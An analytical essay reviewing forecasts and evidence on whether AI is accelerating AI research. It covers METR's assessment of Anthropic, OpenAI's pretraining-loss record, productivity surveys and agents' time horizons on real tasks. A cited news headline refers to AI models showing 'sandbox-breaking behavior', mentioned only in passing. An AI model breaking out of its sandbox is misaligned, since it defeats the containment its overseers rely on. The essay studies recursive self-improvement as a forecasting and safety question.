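Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives probabilities for smaller accelerations. It starts from the point when a laboratory can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour with the same compute. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so fixed compute slows research but never sets a limit.

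One of the model's three main inputs is the initial speed-up. With equal weights for labour and compute, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Together, these make progress about 15 times as fast. Other methods gave estimates from 5 to over 400, and Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

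They also used interviews in which AI researchers estimated that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40%. If that held at every scale, progress would be proportional to compute to the power of 0.22, less than half the weight the model gives compute. But researchers who have never worked with a tenth of their compute may misjudge how much it would slow them, and an intelligence explosion would leave each AI system doing research with far less than a tenth of the compute that a human researcher has now.

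The second input is the returns to research, which determine whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden started from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They raised it to 4 because better software also makes AI systems smarter and because the estimate had left out post-training. They then lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that become available each time hardware scales up, and to 1.2 because the best ideas may be running out. At 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes about 3% less time than the one before, until returns start to fall. They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

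This calculation accounts for the experimental-compute objection by reducing the returns from 4 to 3, which looks like too small a reduction. If labour and compute have equal weight and had been growing equally fast, holding compute fixed would halve the returns to 2. Repeating the later steps with 2 gives a final figure of about 0.8, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden made a smaller reduction partly because growing compute hadn't increased the number of near-frontier experiments. Their median forecast of continued acceleration therefore depends on the same unsettled question as Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

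The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches a physical or mathematical limit. Davidson and Houlden guessed that this limit is 6 to 16 tenfold improvements away. They assumed that the first AI systems able to automate research would need 10²⁸ FLOP of training, about 10,000 times their estimate of what a person's brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They then added guesses about how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

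Running the model with many combinations of these inputs gave the following probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years' worth of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. They warn against trusting the exact numbers. The probabilities also assume that full automation has already happened and that compute sets no limit, so they don't test the objection. But holding compute fixed is pessimistic, since laboratories would probably keep adding chips during the year.

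### Chips for running the AI researchers

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examined whether a fixed stock of inference compute could support such an explosion.

Tadepalli separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, how much research work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. Most earlier models instead treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one, which implies that enough first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

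If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. At that value, automating half the tasks can raise research output at most sixfold, however efficiently AI does its half. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the laboratory has to spread the same chips across them, so it gains no additional AI labour.

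Tadepalli then compared the growth of each with that of research staff, which has been about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, based on four estimates that include the falling cost of reaching a given score on a science test. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by that of staff growth gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

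To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. After removing the part of this growth due to increasing compute, the estimated capability returns are 3.45. Even if this figure is much too high, efficiency is still more likely to be the limit.

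Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from noisy historical data. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

The model deliberately leaves out experimental compute, so it tests only whether a laboratory could run enough AI researchers if they had everything else they needed. By a rough calculation with an elasticity of 1, holding experimental compute fixed lowers efficiency returns of 1.07 to about 0.7 if labour has two-thirds of the weight in research, the share Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their forecast of time horizons. The returns fall to about 0.4 if labour has only a third of the weight, which is closer to one estimate of researchers' share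 of development costs. The top of Tadepalli's range, 2.52, would still allow an explosion if labour's weight is two-thirds, but not if it is a third.

The model also leaves out things that could make an explosion more likely, such as AI systems that choose research directions better than any human. AI researchers and the experiments that test their ideas run on the same stock of chips, so a laboratory that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left for experiments.

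### Experiments that could settle the question

Historical data are unlikely to settle this question, because compute, staff and algorithms have all grown together. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain itself. But two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

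Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have proposed controlled trials in which a laboratory would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, using AI as a cheaper substitute for extra staff. They suggest surveying managers too.

The differences between teams would have to be large. With equal weights, doubling a team's labour multiplies its research effort by 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1 and by 1.47 if it is 2.58, and a laboratory could hardly tell these results apart. Ten times the labour would multiply research effort by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.6, which are much easier to tell apart. Few laboratories could hire ten times as many people for a trial, but they could give a team ten times as many AI assistants.

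Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Researchers could collect improvements that worked in small runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If most still worked, and the small tests had not missed many good ideas, near-frontier experiments would matter less and Davidson's case would be stronger. If many failed, AI researchers, however clever, would have to wait for large experiments.

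Only a few companies have enough chips for the largest of these tests, and they would have to take those chips from other research or customers. A short trial could also overstate the bottleneck. If Jones is right that firms need time to adapt to a new mix of inputs, a team suddenly given ten times as much AI labour might waste most of it in the first month but use it well a year later.

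## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from a single laboratory. METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

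### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. Its staff also held about 15 interviews. thezvi quotes the list at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

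On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The models had improved about as much in twelve months as in the previous 24. From everything it saw, METR also judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

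The estimate depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Six weeks before METR's report, the document for Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5. One would expect the estimate to rise if progress were still accelerating, but the increase also shows how much a few recent models can affect it.

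METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version gave a speed-up near two. The full range was 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which would have been easier than leading, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did.

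The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, by a different method. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that the remaining scores rise only 1.4 times as fast as before. This is a fair criticism of the published curve. However, METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, which outsiders lack, and still concluded that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

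The index may overstate the gain for other reasons too. It covers tasks that software or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. If its normal pace was a quarter higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

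METR also lists reasons the error could be in the other direction. Some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models can do in practice. For example, Rodriguez points out that improvement on mathematics tests has hardly sped up, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

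### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions depended on the removed material, and METR could disclose both that fact and the removal.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes the full statement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

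The benchmark curve is therefore the part of the case that outsiders can examine, but, as the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has pointed out, it isn't the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff disagreed about some of it. One reason to give that judgment some weight is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking to confirm an existing belief.

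Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold, and METR got a figure of 1.97 when it used the private data.

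METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the margin of error, so these data could not have shown exactly when it did.

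### What caused the speed-up

Since METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, something else must explain the change.

For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with no change in the growth of compute, software would have to improve about 3.1 times as fast. This rough estimate assumes that the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. It also assumes that compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so compute provides 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms provide 42%. The algorithmic part would have to rise from 0.42 to 1.32, which means algorithmic efficiency would grow about 31-fold a year instead of threefold. That is hard to believe, which is another reason to suspect that the index overstates the gain. With a speed-up of 1.4, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 8.5-fold a year, which is much more believable.

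METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind that number. One published piece of evidence is that the speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also told METR how Claude had changed their work. One said that colleagues were finding promising directions "because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

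Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from almost none early in the year. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did at least large chunks under close direction on more than 90% of the work, including that 26%. It did not work fully autonomously on any part that Anthropic measured. METR likewise heard that the gains came mainly from assistance, with some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

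The timing alone is weak evidence, because AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace without much help from AI assistants. METR itself thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started Anthropic's acceleration, but METR doubts they could explain why it lasted.

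Experimental compute is another possible cause, and the finding about training compute doesn't rule it out. The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the argument starts from an incentive. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

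software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company responds by doubling experimental compute, software progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

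The same formula gives how much AI would have to help researchers to produce each speed-up. The table uses it with the 58% share for training compute, and shows labour and experimental compute relative to their old trends.

| Speed-up on the index | Speed-up in software progress | Increase in labour needed, compute on its old trend | Increase in labour needed, compute rising equally |
|---|---|---|---|
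| 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 1.9 | 3.1 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 2.8 | 5.3 | 20 | 5.3 |

METR's central figure would require AI assistance worth an eightfold increase in research staff without extra experimental compute, but only a threefold increase with it. Tadepalli's explanation therefore makes the acceleration more plausible and attributes less of it to AI. But the explanation is based on what a laboratory would sensibly do, and confirming it would require Anthropic's records of how it used its chips.

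How much of the acceleration to credit to AI rather than compute is also partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it more useful, AI also helped cause the part that came from compute. But the distinction matters in practice because, as Tadepalli concludes, rules that limited compute for research would slow the acceleration even if AI assistants kept improving.

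METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outside readers can't tell whether METR found experimental compute plentiful or only sufficient for another year.

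### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second laboratory, OpenAI, published a different kind of evidence on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* records the loss of OpenAI's base models (models before post-training) on the company's own code, which they hadn't seen. This measure isn't affected by how well a model has learned to take tests.

METR analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws have diminishing returns, which would suggest a slowdown.

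Extra compute can't plausibly explain the change by itself. If training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would have had to grow 4.5⁷-fold, or about 37,000-fold, a year to make the proportional fall in loss seven times as fast. No company can buy chips at close to that rate. Either OpenAI's methods or data must have improved a great deal, or its newer models must follow a steeper scaling law than its older ones, as transformers did when they replaced LSTMs.

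If the scaling law did become steeper, compute would matter more than before. The record doesn't include how many experiments OpenAI needed to find the improvements, or whether people or AI systems found them. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but this is a forecast of AI's contribution, not a measurement.

The sevenfold figure covers less than a year, and a single successful redesign could produce a steep drop that doesn't continue. The result also depends on the choice of text. Code is more regular than most writing, and if the test includes recent code written by AI, newer models may predict it better for that reason alone. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that models become useful seven times as fast. The record is good evidence that pretraining can still be improved, and it makes an acceleration limited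 to Anthropic less likely. It provides little evidence about whether AI caused the improvements or the acceleration.

### What researchers report and what trials measure

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than any measured change in the pace of progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

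The second point explains much of the gap. By Greenblatt's formula, a real twelvefold increase in research labour would make software progress 3.9 times as fast if experimental compute kept to its old trend. If training compute also kept to its old trend, the index would rise about 2.2 times as fast. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's estimate, but they would be just as consistent with a much smaller uplift that employees had exaggerated.

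"Four times as productive" can also mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a strict test. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having technical employees who did everything four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Mythos passed that test, although staff had reported a fourfold gain. A programmer might honestly report that a task took a quarter of the usual time but forget the hours that AI didn't shorten, or might count work that was only worth doing because AI made it quick.

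METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Better surveys give lower figures. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in its *Featured Research*, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR gives reasons to doubt even that.

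The amount of code written provides evidence that doesn't depend on people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Suppose research output is code^a × (other work)^(1−a), where a is the weight of coding, and other work stays the same. Eight times the code then multiplies output by 2.8 if a is one half, and by 2 if a is one third.

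Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. If half of the new code is padding, the increase is fourfold instead of eightfold, and the two results fall to 2 and 1.6. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR found a similar problem when it studied AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real programming problems. The software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions by recent agents that passed the automatic tests, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

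Controlled trials are the best protection against such errors, but they have become hard to run. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is not evidence about current models. The gap between belief and measurement still matters, because nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed.

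METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February 2026, it reported some evidence of a speed-up but considered the data very weak evidence of its size (METR, 2026). It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Developers who find AI very useful also have the most reason to refuse a job that forbids it on some tasks, so the trial may underestimate the benefit. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

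No trial has measured AI's effect on research at a leading AI laboratory, where people know their tools well and can run many agents at once. There is strong evidence that AI now helps researchers, since METR's assessment, the code counts and the surveys all indicate that it does, but any specific estimate of how many times faster it makes their work is poorly supported.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

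AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to produce an even larger improvement in the next round. In a September 2026 calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

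Multiplying research productivity by 2.7 (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale) would eventually add about 6.5 points. The 6.5 combines how much algorithms improve when researchers become more productive with how many points are gained when algorithms improve. If each point raised productivity by more than 1/6.5 of a unit, the points together would raise it by more than the initial increase, and the next round would be larger.

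Cunningham and colleagues then compared the threshold with a fourfold uplift over a rise of 16 points. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 16 gives about 0.09, or 9% a point. That is below the 15% threshold, so the feedback amplifies progress but fades away. For example, if something doubled research productivity, the index would eventually gain 4.5 points. Those points would multiply productivity by about 1.48, which would add another 2.5 points, and then 1.4. The total would level off at about 10 points, more than twice the direct effect.

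This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The 15% threshold is based on threefold improvement a year, but Anson Ho's best guess for all training is tenfold. If the same research effort produced tenfold improvement, research was ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, times as productive as the calibration assumes. With the other inputs unchanged, the 6.5 becomes 13.6 and the threshold falls to 1/13.6, or about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be above the threshold, and the acceleration would sustain itself. The estimate would equal the threshold if algorithms improved about sevenfold a year.

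However, keeping the other inputs unchanged is a strong assumption. The index has risen by a known amount, so if algorithms improved faster than researchers thought, effective compute also grew faster, and each tenfold increase in it must have added fewer points to the index. With this correction, and with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the threshold falls only to about 11%, just above the estimated 9%.

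The fourfold uplift is no more certain. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of that size for Mythos, but Redwood Research doubted it. If the true uplift over the same 16 points were twofold, the gain would be only about 4% per point, below even the lowest threshold. A twelvefold uplift, as in the latest Slack polls, would give 15.5% per point and pass every threshold, but only if it came within the same 16 points. The newest models have probably risen further than that on the index, which would make the gain per point smaller.

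## How close are current systems to doing real work unaided?

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about nine decades. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes the announcement of a proof made with Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 also finished, largely on its own, a black hole calculation that physicists had found too laborious to complete in 2003.

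Anthropic says Fable 5 made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe in one day, and that a team would have needed at least two months. Fable 5.2 later coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

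People still direct and check most work, even at the companies that build these systems. Anthropic found no part of its research that Claude did with full autonomy. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. When Epoch AI tried six recent models on its staff's work, none did any task to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

People who expect rapid automation point out that models can complete increasingly long tasks. Sceptics reply that models are too unreliable at those tasks, and that the tasks are too tidy to represent real jobs.

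### The latest time horizons

During 2026 the best models became too capable for the tests METR uses to measure time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. In February METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that the suite contained few tasks the newest models couldn't do. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, and METR called its measurements above that level unreliable.

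In November, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

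METR's best-known chart shows time horizons at 50% success, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours. For newer models, Naam extrapolates from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which implies 80% horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50% success rate a low bar and argues that a chart based on it doesn't address reliability at all. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are alike. But it hasn't measured a 99% horizon, so nobody knows how long a task current models can complete 99 times out of 100. Measuring that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

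### Why long tasks punish small errors

The two horizons can be far apart. In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

AI systems struggle with long tasks partly because small errors add up. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time. With 1,000 steps, even 99.9% reliability per step gives only a 37% chance. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly described the agents of that time as struggling more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

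The same arithmetic explains how horizons can grow so quickly. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, even though each step becomes only 0.9 percentage points more reliable.

Accumulating errors don't explain all of the gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons. If mistakes came at a steady rate, a model's chance of completing a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of h.

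| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if errors came at a steady rate | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 h | About 5 h | 4 h |

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Opus 4.5 failed some short tasks and succeeded at some long ones, so its success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer, and the 50% and 80% points were far apart. METR's suite also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so a few odd failures could change the result a lot.

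Between the two models, the 50% horizon grew about threefold and the 80% horizon about ninefold. This suggests that unreliability isn't a fixed weakness of AI, although two noisy measurements can't establish a trend.

A model can also recover from its mistakes. If the model in the 100-step example corrected half of its errors, its chance of success would rise from 37% to 61%, and if it corrected nine out of ten, to 90%. A model's ability to check its own work can therefore matter as much as its skill at each step.

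### What happens on real work

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of agents doing work that somebody needed. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In an earlier version of the analysis, from September, over half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. For that version, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether the agent had achieved what the researcher asked for, and left out unclear outcomes.

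As a rough estimate, a METR-style curve through the two October success rates gives a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March rates give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie far outside the range of the data.

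Naam reached a similar result with more of OpenAI's data. After adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon is 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from METR's tests give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

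Much of the gap arises because METR timed outsiders, who needed 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers when Kwa and colleagues compared them. Dividing OpenAI's 33-fold gap by those figures still leaves a large gap, between two- and sevenfold.

Some of the remainder may come from the choice of tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. The success rate would understate the improvement if researchers began delegating vaguer and harder requests, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak points. OpenAI's figures also don't include a human comparison, and a new colleague would sometimes get the same brief request wrong too. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia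 artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand against what they would expect of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which limits how far a company can rely on models to check one another.

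An average of 82% is impressive, but a report that is 82% right still needs someone who can find and fix the rest. Epoch AI's tasks come from one small research organisation, so results on them are weak evidence of how well current systems would do other work, such as bookkeeping or customer service.

A model's score can vary greatly with how a test defines success. The Decoder reported in June that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test made from real problems in public software projects, but only 29.3% on FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition that applies the standards of production software. The older Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition introduced in October, counts a change as a success if the project's maintainer would accept it. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on this version, the best result in Anthropic's launch announcement. About half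 of the changes by one of the strongest models would therefore need more work or be discarded.

The evidence on office work is similarly mixed. In OpenAI's original GDPval test, professionals compared a model's document or spreadsheet with one by an experienced colleague. On GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. This result compares two models, so it doesn't show how often a client would accept the work.

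Another test in the same launch, AA-AnalystAgent, consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, this score would require about 91% accuracy on each attempt.

ShellBench, a test of everyday personal tasks, draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents. Models have to work through emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and attempted scams. *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (UA.News) reports that even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. The test didn't cover the software around consumer products such as OpenAI's Dots, so those products might do better or worse.

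### Which tasks people can hand over

OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of research work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives some details.

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
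| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

This pattern depends on more than the length of a task. Agents tend to do well when someone can easily check the result, when feedback comes quickly, and when everything they need to know is written down. How much people can safely delegate then depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Easy checking matters most in mathematics. If a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of finding one, and a proof checker such as Lean can identify it with almost no effort. A success rate too low for office work is therefore enough to solve a famous problem. The mathematical results are still strong evidence of ability, because no number of attempts would help a model that couldn't produce the necessary ideas. But they don't show how often the model would be right on a single attempt at a task that only an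 expert can judge.

Models are also easier to train on work that is easy to check. Reinforcement learning needs a clear and fairly quick signal of what succeeded. It has worked well for code and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. METR's November update included work that is hard to check. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

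AI's weakness at coming up with research ideas may not last. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Infobae reports that another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

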